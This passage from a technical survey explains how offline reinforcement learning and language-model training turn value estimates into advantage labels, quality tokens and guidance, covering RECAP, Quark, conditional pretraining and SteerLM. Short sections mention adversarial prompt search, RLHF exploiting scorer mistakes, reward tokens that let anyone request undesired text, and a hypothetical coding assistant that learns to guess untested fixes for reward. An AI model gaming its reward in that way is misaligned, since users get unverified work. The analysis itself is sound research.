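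*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small test to show that direct optimization also has a limitation. The best action is the point (0, 0), the critic is exact, and the log contains 10,000 actions scattered around (2, 2). The cloning term pulls the policy towards the data. If the value term −‖a‖² and a squared cloning error had equal weight, the policy would settle at (1, 1), even with an exact critic. Of the three cloning terms tried, one came closest to the best action, and its use of advantage weights may have been the reason. But weighted cloning alone would also struggle here, since fewer than 30 of the 10,000 recorded actions would normally fall within 0.5 of the best one.

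Papers now routinely compare extraction methods. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) compares its own method with weighted regression and another form of direct optimization, using the same architecture for all three. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new critic with two extraction methods and finds the critic competitive when paired with either.

Researchers still use weighted cloning from a critic, despite Park and colleagues' advice. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) builds on it for robots, on the grounds that a bootstrapped critic makes better use of old data. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses advantages from an IQL critic to guide a newer type of policy.

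### The two-action example and a wrong critic

With an exact critic, weighted cloning gives the gamble a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.25/β)), where 0.25 is the gap between the two Q-values. AWR with expected returns gives the same probability. The table compares this probability with the one that results when the critic overestimates the gamble's Q-value by 0.5.

| β | Gamble, exact critic | Expected return | Gamble, wrong critic | Expected return |
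|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.89 | 56% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.98 | 92% | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 1.00 | 99.3% | 0.75 |

Lowering the temperature now favours the safe action, whereas with sampled returns it favours the gamble. But a lower temperature strengthens whatever ranking the critic has learned, even a wrong one. An error that raises the critic's estimate of the gamble by more than 0.25 relative to the safe action reverses the preference, while an error that raises both estimates equally has no effect.

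In 2020, Wang and colleagues used a similar choice to argue for a critic. Their gamble gave a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the safe action gave 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded actions were gambles. Weighting by sampled returns favours the gamble at every temperature. Exact Q-values are higher for the safe action, but because the gamble is twice as common in the data, exponential weights based on them favour the safe action only when β is below about 0.58. CRR's filter would remove the gamble entirely.

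In one-step problems like these, more data corrects the critic's estimates but not weights based on sampled returns. With only four recorded gambles in the two-action example, there is a 26% chance that at least two won, which would make the gamble look better than the safe action. With 100 gambles, the chance that the gamble looks better is about 3%.

Over longer episodes, bootstrapping can spread errors instead of averaging them out, and the expectile makes overestimates more harmful than underestimates. Suppose two equally common actions are both worth 0, but the critic puts one at +1 and the other at −1. At τ = 0.9, the state's value becomes 0.8, and this error then enters the Q-values of every action that leads there. IQL reduces the problem by taking the lower of two Q-functions' estimates. In CRR, Wang and colleagues found that overestimation made poor recorded actions look better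 relative to the policy's own actions as training went on. The policy then copied more of the poor actions, which could eventually lower its performance.

Even an accurate value function gives bad weights if the method doesn't learn a Q-function. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes a variant of IQL that learns only V and estimates the advantage as V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the one next state in the log. This estimate credits the action with any luck in the transition. If winning the gamble led to a state worth 3 and losing it led to a state worth 0, the gamble's probability at β = 1 would be 68%, as with AWR.

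The extraction method also affects how much the critic's errors harm the policy. Weighted cloning can favour the wrong recorded action, but it has no gradient pulling it towards unrecorded ones. Direct optimization follows the critic's gradient, which can lead to actions whose values the critic overestimates, and relies on its cloning term to prevent this.

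## The π*0.6 robot policy: conditioning on estimated advantage

Implicit Q-learning turns a critic's advantage estimates into weights. A policy can also take the estimates as an input, an approach that Kumar and colleagues tried on small simulated tasks in 2019. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence applied it to π*0.6, a large policy for household and factory robots.

The training method in _π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements.

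### The model and its data

RECAP starts from an earlier model, π0.6, built on a 4-billion-parameter network that reads text and images. A second network, with 860 million parameters, outputs short sequences of joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second. It uses flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in small steps.

The training data come from three sources:

- Demonstrations by people, amounting to tens of thousands of hours across many tasks and robots.
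- The robot's own attempts, which people label as successes or failures.
- Corrections, in which an expert takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.

Amin and colleagues first train a value model and the policy on the demonstrations. For each target task, they fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of that task, let the robot practise, and retrain both models on everything recorded for the task so far. They can repeat the practice and retraining. Each round of retraining starts from the pre-trained models, which they found helps prevent drift.

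### From outcomes to a text label

Each step before the last gives a reward of −1, a successful final step gives 0, and a failed final step gives a large penalty. In a successful episode, the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining. The value model, a separate network, learns by classification to predict which of 201 bins the observed return falls into. The value estimate V is the average of its predicted distribution. The model uses no bootstrapping and estimates the value of the mixture of policies in the data. Amin and colleagues concede that a Q-function trained off-policy would be closer to optimal, but they found this approach simple and reliable.

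During practice on a task, the advantage of an action comes from the next 50 steps:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉ + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ)

where o is what the robot observes. Suppose the value model predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 920. The advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original estimate. During pre-training, the whole observed return replaces the 50-step sum and the later estimate, which is cheaper to compute but noisier.

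_π*0.6_ (Physical Intelligence, 2025), a web page, illustrates credit assignment with an espresso machine. If the robot grasps the portafilter (the handle that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, the trouble appears only later, when the robot tries to insert the portafilter. If the value model has learned that such grasps tend to precede failures, its estimate falls right after the grasp, so the grasp gets the low advantage rather than the insertion.

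RECAP then reduces each advantage to one of two labels. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The threshold varies by task and is set so that about 30% of the demonstration data is positive in pre-training, and generally about 40% of the robot's attempts in later rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, only about 10% is positive.

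Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the critic's estimate. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but note that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

### Training and prompting

The policy is trained with a behaviour cloning loss, with the instruction and the advantage label as extra inputs. For continuous movements, a squared flow-matching error replaces the log-probability. Every example, including failures, has the same weight. Amin and colleagues preferred this to advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which discards or gives almost no weight to much of the data. Training omits the label at random 30% of the time, so the network also learns to act without it.

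At run time, the prompt always contains "Advantage: positive". The policy doesn't need a value estimate because it learned during training to associate actions with labels that reflect the critic's estimates.

### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

The tests used a robot with two arms and three cameras. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policy with the same model trained only on demonstrations, before it practised on the task.

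| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change in throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 2 rounds of 300 attempts | Up 50% | Over 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%; failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Over 90%; failures about halved |
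| Assembling a box | 600 s | 2 rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Doubled | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

Box-assembly throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

These results are impressive for tasks involving cloth, liquids and cardboard, but they are the developer's own, and the two accounts differ in places. Physical Intelligence's web page reports that practice more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput for espresso. But if practice halved the failures and left the success rate slightly above 90%, the earlier rate must have been about 80%, which could not double.

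Another test targeted one mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes collected for the same test.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with AWR and a version of PPO on the T-shirt task, using the data from RECAP's own practice. Both baselines had far lower throughput than RECAP. AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the advantage label, because both baselines started from the ordinary π0.6 model, while RECAP started from a model already pre-trained with advantage labels. Neither baseline cloned only the positive actions, a comparison that would have shown whether the negative examples help. This omission matters because filtered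 cloning did so well against the Decision Transformer. The T-shirt results still show that the method can improve a policy without corrections, since that task used none.

Other groups have built on the method. *WCM* (2026) describes RECAP and AWR as widely used and runs both with a new critic in seven tasks on a different robot arm. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds a model that predicts future states and values, and gives both predictions to the policy as inputs.

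*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy with a progress label between 0 and 1. Successful episodes and corrections get 1, and the actions that led to a mistake get 0. Failed episodes start with a higher label if they resemble successful ones, and the label decays towards 0. The policy always receives a 1 at run time. In tests where the experimenters disturbed the task, the method raised average success from 20% to 75%, a gain that reflects both the labels and new recovery data. The label measures progress along a recorded episode, not advantage, but the result supports the broader idea of training on failures and labelling them as failures.

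### Guidance as policy improvement

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, provide the theory behind RECAP's label. Their method, CFGRL, borrows classifier-free guidance from image generation, where it makes a picture match its description more closely. One network learns to act both with and without a label o that marks good actions. At each step from noise to action, the sampler follows the direction

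∇ₐ log π̂(a | s) + w [∇ₐ log π̂(a | s, o) − ∇ₐ log π̂(a | s)]

where π̂ is the policy that produced the data and w is the guidance weight. The bracket is the change in direction that the label causes. By Bayes' rule, π̂(a | s, o) / π̂(a | s) is proportional to p(o | s, a), the probability that the action gets the label, so the direction corresponds to the policy

π_w(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) · p(o | s, a)^w

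Setting w = 0 gives plain cloning, and w = 1 gives the conditioned policy. Increasing w further strengthens the effect of the label without more training, whereas AWR would need retraining for each new temperature.

Frans and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as π̂ if the probability of the label is proportional to a bounded, non-negative function f(A) that never decreases as the true advantage A rises. Within any one state, f(A) gives actions with higher Q-values at least as much weight as the others, so weighting actions by f(A) can't lower their average Q-value. Because this holds in every state, the standard policy improvement theorem extends the result to whole episodes.

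Raising f to any positive power w preserves these properties, so the theorem covers every guidance weight. Frans and colleagues have also stated that a larger weight always improves on a smaller one. This is true for a single decision, but it can fail over several. (Their acknowledgements thank a reader for finding a problem in a theorem in an earlier draft, without naming the theorem.)

Suppose one opening action ends the episode with a return of 0.6, and the other leads to a second choice between returns of 1 and 0. The data come from a policy that picks each action with equal probability, so the second opening is worth 0.5 and has the lower advantage. With f(A) = exp(A), the expected return is 0.55 at guidance weight w = 0, about 0.75 at w = 4 and 0.60 at w = 50. At high w, the policy almost always picks the return of 1 when it reaches the second choice, but it rarely takes the opening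 that leads there. This happens because the advantages are calculated from the old policy's later choices, even though the new policy would choose better. Douglas and colleagues found the same incoherence in predictors conditioned on success.

CFGRL's main experiments label an action good when its estimated advantage is at least zero, so f is either 0 or 1. Raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged, so the weight w would make no difference if the network learned f perfectly. In practice, performance generally rose with w up to a point and then sometimes fell, presumably because the network learns a blurred version of the boundary between good and bad actions.

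With an IQL critic, CFGRL scored highest or tied for highest on 13 of 17 simulated tasks. On one manipulation task it succeeded 50% of the time, while the better of the two other methods tested succeeded 16% of the time. But in a large point-robot maze it reached 75%, while two other methods reached 98%. Many of the differences are uncertain because there were only four training runs per task.

Frans and colleagues also applied guidance to goal-conditioned cloning, without a critic. The label is the goal itself, and p(o | s, a) is the chance of reaching it after the action. At w = 3, the success rate rose from 4% to 30% in a giant point-robot maze and from 13% to 37% on a cube task with camera images. It fell slightly on a few tasks, and on some puzzles it stayed near zero with every method.

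Amin and colleagues mostly use w = 1 on real robots, with weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where useful. Higher weights can push movements to the edge of what the policy has learned and make them too aggressive, so the team controls selectivity through the threshold instead.

### Whether luck reaches the label

A true advantage compares expected outcomes instead of recording what happened, as a return label does. In the two-action example, the safe action has an advantage of +0.125 and the gamble −0.125, so a policy conditioned on positive advantage always plays safe. To get the same behavior from return conditioning, the user would need to know which return the safe action produces.

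RECAP's estimate only partly achieves this because the critic learns V, not Q, so any luck in the 50 observed steps stays in the label. As with Kumar and colleagues' advantages, a gamble gets +2.125 if it wins immediately and −0.875 if it loses.

| Advantage in the label | Threshold | Probability of the gamble | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Observed | 0 | 20% | 0.95 |
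| Observed | 1 | 100% | 0.75 |

With a threshold of zero, all the safe actions and a quarter of the gambles are positive, so four fifths of the positive examples are safe. Guidance with w = 2 then reduces the gamble's probability from 20% to 6%. But a stricter threshold increases the error, because if only the top eighth of the data counts as positive, every positive example is a winning gamble. RECAP's 10% setting for T-shirts would be risky in an environment like this, though folding cloth probably depends much less on luck.

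As with TD(λ), luck affects the label less when the payout is delayed. If the payout comes more than 50 steps after the action, an accurate V keeps the luck out of the label unless something reveals the result sooner. The pre-training estimate, however, includes luck from the entire episode.

Using a later value estimate also helps with stitching. On the map with two roads and a junction, the average recorded return is −7.5 from the start and −5.5 from the junction. If the advantage estimate uses observed rewards only up to the junction and then the average return from there, it is −1 − 5.5 + 7.5 = +1 for the valley road and −1 for the hill road. The bridge also has a positive advantage, so the policy takes the best route, even though no recording contains it. With the full observed return, the valley road's advantage would be −11 + 7.5 = −3.5, and the policy would choose the hill road.

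### What two levels discard

A two-level label does not distinguish a slightly better action from a much better one. Suppose three equally common actions have advantages of +2, +0.1 and −2.1. Conditioning on "positive" splits the probability evenly between the first two, for an average advantage of 1.05. A threshold of 1 would pick out the best action, but RECAP uses one threshold for a whole task. In another state, where the best recorded action has an advantage of only +0.1, the same threshold would label everything negative. The policy would have no positive examples to copy there and would have to generalize from other states. Repeating the loop can recover some of this lost distinction, because an action that is only slightly better than average falls below average as the policy improves.

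The cut also changes how the critic's errors affect the policy. In the two-action example, overestimating the gamble's Q-value by 0.2 does no harm, because the safe action's advantage is still positive, at 0.025. Overestimating it by 0.5 reverses both labels, and the policy gambles every time. At a moderate temperature, exponential weights change less sharply with the same error. If the critic underestimates the state's value by more than 0.125, both actions become positive and the policy reverts to plain cloning.

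Keeping the advantage as a number would avoid the cut, but it causes two other problems, according to *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* by Zhou and Levine (2026), who both also worked on the Physical Intelligence paper. First, the number may have little effect on the network's output. On 20 simulated tasks, they trained a policy of the kind Kumar and colleagues had proposed. Changing the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile altered the policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Replacing the correct advantages with random ones hardly changed the gradient of its loss, and using a transformer did not solve the problem.

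Second, a policy conditioned on a numerical advantage favors actions whose advantage is close to that number, so it avoids better actions as well as worse ones. Zhou and Levine show that ordinary guidance strengthens this effect. If the label y equals the advantage A plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², guidance multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−w(y − A)²/2σ²), which is largest when A = y.

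Their solution, contrastive guidance, uses a high label y₊ and a low label y₋. It adds w times the difference between the two conditioned directions to the unconditioned one. The A² terms cancel, leaving

π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/β), where 1/β = w(y₊ − y₋)/σ²

This is AWR's target policy, but training it requires no exponential weights in the loss. To make the network respond to the label, Zhou and Levine train it to predict only a correction to an unconditioned policy. They also add training examples by sampling actions from that policy and estimating their advantages with the critic. The full method outperformed earlier ones on 26 long simulated tasks with sparse rewards. The extra examples reintroduce a risk that RECAP avoids, because the critic must evaluate actions that were never taken.

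## Reward tokens in language models: Quark and preference-conditioned pretraining

RECAP gives the robot its advantage label as a few words in the prompt. Researchers had used the same technique with language models for years, usually with one label for a whole text or sentence, which is return conditioning with a single reward at the end. A scorer rates each text, and the model trains on the text with a token for its score in front. To generate text, the user supplies the token for a high score.

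### Control codes

The forerunner is CTRL, a Salesforce language model with 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a control code, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. The loss is the usual one for language models, with the code as an extra input. Given the opening words "A knife", the model writes a frightening scene under the code Horror and a review of a kitchen tool under Reviews.

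Most of CTRL's codes describe a kind of text, not its quality, but reviews came with ratings, and a rating could follow the main code. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used high and low ratings to get positive and negative text from CTRL. This is close to a reward token, although the rating is for the product, not the writing.

### How Quark works

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced the code with a measure of reward and added a loop that collects new data. Quark (from "quantized reward konditioning") starts with a pretrained model p₀, a set of prompts, and a reward function such as a classifier for offensive language. Each round has three steps:

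1. Sample a continuation for every prompt, score it, and add it to a pool of all the samples so far.
2. Sort the pool by score and cut it into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own token, from r₁ for the worst to r_K for the best.
3. Train the model to predict each continuation from its prompt and its quantile's token.

The first samples come from p₀. After that, the model writes with the best token, r_K, in front of the prompt, and it does the same after training. For a continuation y of prompt x in quantile k, the loss is

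− log p_θ(y | x, r_k) + β Σₜ KL(p₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t, r_k))

where y_<t is the continuation before token t. The second term penalizes departures from the original model, and β, normally 0.05, sets its strength. There is no critic, and every quantile has an equal share of the training.

Ranking removes the need to choose a target return. The user asks for the best quantile without knowing which scores it contains, and those scores rise as the loop continues. Suppose there is one prompt, five quantiles, a perfect fit and no penalty. After one round, the token for the best quantile produces texts from the top 20% of what p₀ would write. These samples then displace older ones from the best quantile, so the token produces texts from the top 6.7% after two rounds and the top 2.9% after three.

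If the model fit the data perfectly, training only on the best quantile would give the same policy. Lu and colleagues tried this on the toxicity task described below. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the text became less fluent and much more repetitive. The proportion of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43, probably because the model overfitted to a small set of samples. The poorer samples therefore seem to help the model keep its general language ability.

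Another version trained on the best quantile without reward tokens, and its toxic share was 14.6%. This difference is puzzling because a token that precedes every training example carries no information. Both versions therefore amount to filtering, and some other detail of the training must have caused the difference.

### Quark against PPO

For the toxicity test, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts that tend to draw offensive continuations. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude a comment is. They compared Quark with their own implementation of PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. It also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values suggest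 more fluent writing.

| Method | Toxic, similar prompts | Perplexity | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 52.0% | 11.3 | 61.0% | 13.0 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 4.8% | 15.5 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 1.8% | 14.5 |

Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the test score, so human judgements are an important check. The paper reports that people found Quark's text less toxic than every baseline's, but its table shows a tie with PPO on prompts like those in training, where each method won 12% of the comparisons. On the story prompts, Quark won 15% and PPO 8%. Raters also found Quark's text more fluent on both sets of prompts.

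In the sentiment test, models had to continue negative prompts positively and positive prompts negatively. GPT-2 never continued a negative prompt positively, while CTRL with a high rating did so 18.9% of the time, PPO 43.1% and Quark 46.6%. For positive prompts, the share of positive continuations fell from 99.1% to 32.2% with PPO and 27.5% with Quark.

The third test, on repetitive text, used a smaller GPT-2 and had no PPO baseline. The original model repeated 69% of its word pairs. Quark reduced this to 40%, but unlikelihood training, a loss that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, reduced it to 24%. Combining the two methods reduced it to 19%, and human raters clearly preferred the combination to either method alone.

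Quark consistently beats PPO, but mostly by small margins, and the comparison used a single implementation of PPO on one model. The rewards were also easy, since a classifier can recognize rudeness or cheerfulness from a few sentences.

### Scores throughout pretraining

Quark corrects a model that has already learned from unselected text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead used scores from the first step of pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python that follows the standard style guide. Automatic tools scored every sentence or line of code. Five objectives used these scores R in different ways:

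| Objective | Use of the score |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score |
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments |
| Reward-weighted regression | Weights each segment by exp(R/β) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights each token by exp((R − V)/β), where V is the network's own estimate of R |

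In conditional training, 1% of segments had no token, which slightly improved general ability. To generate text, the user starts the prompt with the "good" token. For the two tasks in ordinary language, Korbak and colleagues also stopped the model from generating either token. This makes sense because the training documents contain bad sentences preceded by the "bad" token, so a model that could generate that token could then write a bad sentence.

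Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To measure the loss of capability, Korbak and colleagues estimated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only objective that gave one of the best available trade-offs on all three tasks. Filtering produced the cleanest code style, but it reduced capability the most on the personal-information and code tasks.

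The methods ranked differently on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that tests whether generated code works. Filtering and both weighted regressions matched or beat conditional training, and only filtering caught up with ordinary pretraining on one of the two measures.

Otherwise, both weighted regressions did poorly. They scored slightly better than ordinary pretraining but clearly lost capability. Their weights may explain why the gain was so small. The toxicity reward lies between −1 and 0, and β was tuned to 1, so in reward-weighted regression the most toxic sentence still counts exp(−1) = 37% as much as a harmless one. For personal information, with β = 10, no weight can fall below 90%. Training with these weights is almost plain cloning, whereas conditioning on a "good" token can keep bad sentences out of the output however common they are in the training data.

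Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that caused bad outputs. After ten rounds, models trained with conditional training still scored up to ten times lower for toxicity and personal information than models trained with ordinary pretraining. The scores kept rising, however, so a longer search would probably have found prompts that caused worse outputs.

### Early or late feedback

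Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and correct it afterwards. Korbak and colleagues compared this with conditional training from the start, keeping the total data the same. On personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback only in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth. (The paper gives the length of this last feedback phase as 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a slip for 330 million.) A model with late feedback was as vulnerable after one round of prompt search as the model with feedback throughout was after ten.

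This supports using scores during pretraining, but it does not show that conditional pretraining beats RLHF, because all the reported fine-tuning was supervised. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results with it were not competitive.

### Quality labels at larger scale

Later work has used labels mainly to make pretraining more efficient, with mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that putting a document's URL before its text sped up training, while a quality score made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores do help. A large released model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained with labels for type, language, domain and source, but these do not rank texts by quality.

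*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of quality tokens. The team, from NVIDIA and several universities, includes Quark's first author. A language model reads each document once, scores its style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and assigns it one of five labels from "low" to "high". A new model then trains on each label followed by its document.

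A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks with labels and 43.1 without. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2, while its score on one science benchmark fell by two points. In further tests, the labelled models needed up to 2.8 times less computation to reach the same performance, including the computation used for labelling. Without a label in the prompt, they did about as well as ordinary models, which fits the theory that a model with no requested score should imitate the whole mixture.

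Cui and colleagues also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model from two late checkpoints, after 12 and 18 trillion tokens, on specialized mathematics or code.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Further training, no labels | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Further training, labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
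| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Further training, no labels | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Further training, labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Training with labels beat ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons. But at 18 trillion tokens, further training on mathematics made the model worse at mathematics even with labels, though less so than without them. The gains were smaller when Cui and colleagues applied labels during supervised fine-tuning on conversations, averaging about one to two points.

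Training with labels can make a model perform worse when the user leaves them out of the prompt. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt. The disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts.

### Safety tags and stronger control

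In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a tag into harmful passages while pretraining a model of 1.7 billion parameters. When the model writes, a search procedure prefers continuations that make the tag unlikely to come next. The tag's probability therefore acts as a small critic, unlike a "good" token, which the model is conditioned on. The combination of tagging, filtering, rewritten documents and examples of refusals reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

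Labeling text by its source can also reduce toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models on text labeled with its web address, then prompted them with Wikipedia's address. The samples were significantly less toxic on the measure Korbak and colleagues used.

A prompt can still work against a label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a simple decomposition. If f is a hidden attribute of the text, such as its source or tone, an ordinary language model predicts the next token as

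p(xₜ | x_<t) = Σ_f p(xₜ | x_<t, f) · p(f | x_<t)

The last factor is the model's estimate of the attribute, which the prompt can change. For example, a few sentences in the style of an angry forum make angry text more likely. Supplying the attribute f directly removes the need for this estimate, but a control token in the same sequence as the text can still lose influence as the text gets longer.

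The 3-billion-parameter model from Castillo and colleagues has a separate network for the control signal, which the part that generates text can read but not alter. The signal consists of 844 features of the coming text that the user can turn on or off, rather than one "good" or "bad" token. Training also splices together segments of different documents, so that the earlier text is a less reliable guide than the signal. Castillo and colleagues report that the model was about as easy to steer as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model of similar size, and resisted adversarial prompts much better, though it was trained on less than 5% as many tokens. *MOSAIC* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and learns only a few control tokens for each safety rule. SteerLM conditions on several scored attributes at once.

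### Reward tokens and RLHF

A large part of Quark's appeal in 2022 was that it needed fewer resources than PPO. PPO trains a value model alongside the language model, and *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) notes that the value model is at least as large as the language model. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) explains that the value model is also hard to train because only the finished text receives a score. Quark needs neither a value model nor PPO's limits on each update, and Lu and colleagues found it more stable and faster to train.

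This advantage has since shrunk. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. It halves PPO's memory overhead and cuts the time per training step by more than 60%. Quark also has to generate and score new text throughout training, as RLHF does. Conditional pretraining avoids this because it scores each document only once, using a scorer that can be much smaller than the model being trained.

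The two approaches also have different target policies. The ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty is the target policy of advantage-weighted regression, with p₀ as the behaviour policy and a whole text as the action. That policy gives more weight to an excellent answer than to a good one, whereas a quantile token, like RECAP's labels, treats all answers that share it alike. Quark makes finer distinctions only by using more quantiles or more rounds. A fixed corpus allows no further rounds, so conditioning on a "good" token can at best reproduce the good part of the data. RLHF can raise the score further, but like Quark's loop, it may do so by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

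Among these studies, Quark's results are the only direct evidence of how peak performance compares with RLHF's, and they are for GPT-2. The benefits at larger scale were measured against ordinary training. They are good evidence for adding labels to pretraining, but much weaker evidence for replacing RLHF with labels.

Training with reward tokens deliberately teaches the model to produce undesired text as well. Korbak and colleagues see this as an advantage over filtering, but anyone who can supply the "bad" token can ask for such text. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the low-reward tokens from a model before releasing it. This removes the easiest way to request bad text, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned. Only filtering keeps such text out of the model to begin with. RLHF does not erase it afterwards, because large models are slow to forget their training data.

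### Where luck matters

Gambles misled the Decision Transformer because their outcomes depended on chance in the environment. In text generation, by contrast, the word a model chooses is always the word added to the text, and a classifier gives the same text the same score every time. A high-scoring text from the pool would therefore score just as well if the model wrote it again.

Suppose a model begins a sentence with "you" or "we" equally often, and 40% of the sentences with "you" turn out offensive, compared with 10% of those with "we". An ideal model conditioned on "good" chooses "you" 40% of the time. Although "we" seems safer, the model can finish either opening without giving offence, because the rest of the sentence is also conditioned on "good". The coin-flipping corridor worked in the same way.

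When scores are noisy, conditioning on the best reward token again favors lucky samples. Suppose the two actions in the earlier example are two replies to one prompt. Raters always give the safe reply 1 point, while one in four gives the risky reply 3 points and the others give it 0. If a single rater scores each sample, the data are the same as before. With five quantiles, the best one contains every risky reply that got 3 points, which is an eighth of the pool, and safe replies fill the rest. After one round, conditioning on the best token therefore produces the risky reply 62.5% of the time. If each round adds equally many samples, this rises to 70% after the second round and keeps rising in later rounds. With eight quantiles, it is 100% after the first round.

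The bias arises when some texts divide opinion more than others. If every text has the same spread of random error, a better text is still more likely to reach the top quantile, and noise only weakens the label. Averaging several ratings before sorting reduces both problems. The results of Cui and colleagues fit this. When they labelled a whole mixture of documents, noisy scores on general web text seemed to dilute the benefit, and labelling only the 15% with clearer differences in quality did about as well. For one set of conversations, replacing single scores with a ranking based on seven comparisons per document raised the average result from 45.4 to 46.1. Averaging does not correct a scorer's consistent mistakes, such as a toxicity classifier's social bias.

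The other source of luck is text the model does not write. In a conversation, the user writes every other message, and an assistant that searches the web or runs programs receives results it cannot control. Suppose a coding assistant can either test a fix before answering, which takes time and gets a middling score, or guess. A guess gets the top score if the fix works and the lowest if it fails. Only lucky guesses then receive the highest reward token, so a model conditioned on that token learns to guess.

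This problem did not arise in Quark's tests, because each one ended after a single continuation. The fine-tuning experiments of Cui and colleagues come closer to it, because they use one label for an entire conversation, including the user's part, while at run time the label can affect only the assistant's part. Labeling each reply by its expected outcome would avoid crediting the assistant for a helpful user or a lucky search, but it would require a critic.

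## SteerLM: conditioning a language model on several attributes

A quality label lets a user ask for better text, but not specify how it should be better. SteerLM, a method from NVIDIA, scores each reply separately on attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and the user sets the desired scores in the prompt. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented it as an alternative to RLHF that needs only supervised training.

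### The four steps

1. **Train an attribute model.** In Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, volunteers rated each reply. Dong and colleagues kept seven of the 13 ratings, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A language model learns to read a prompt and a reply and write out the seven scores.
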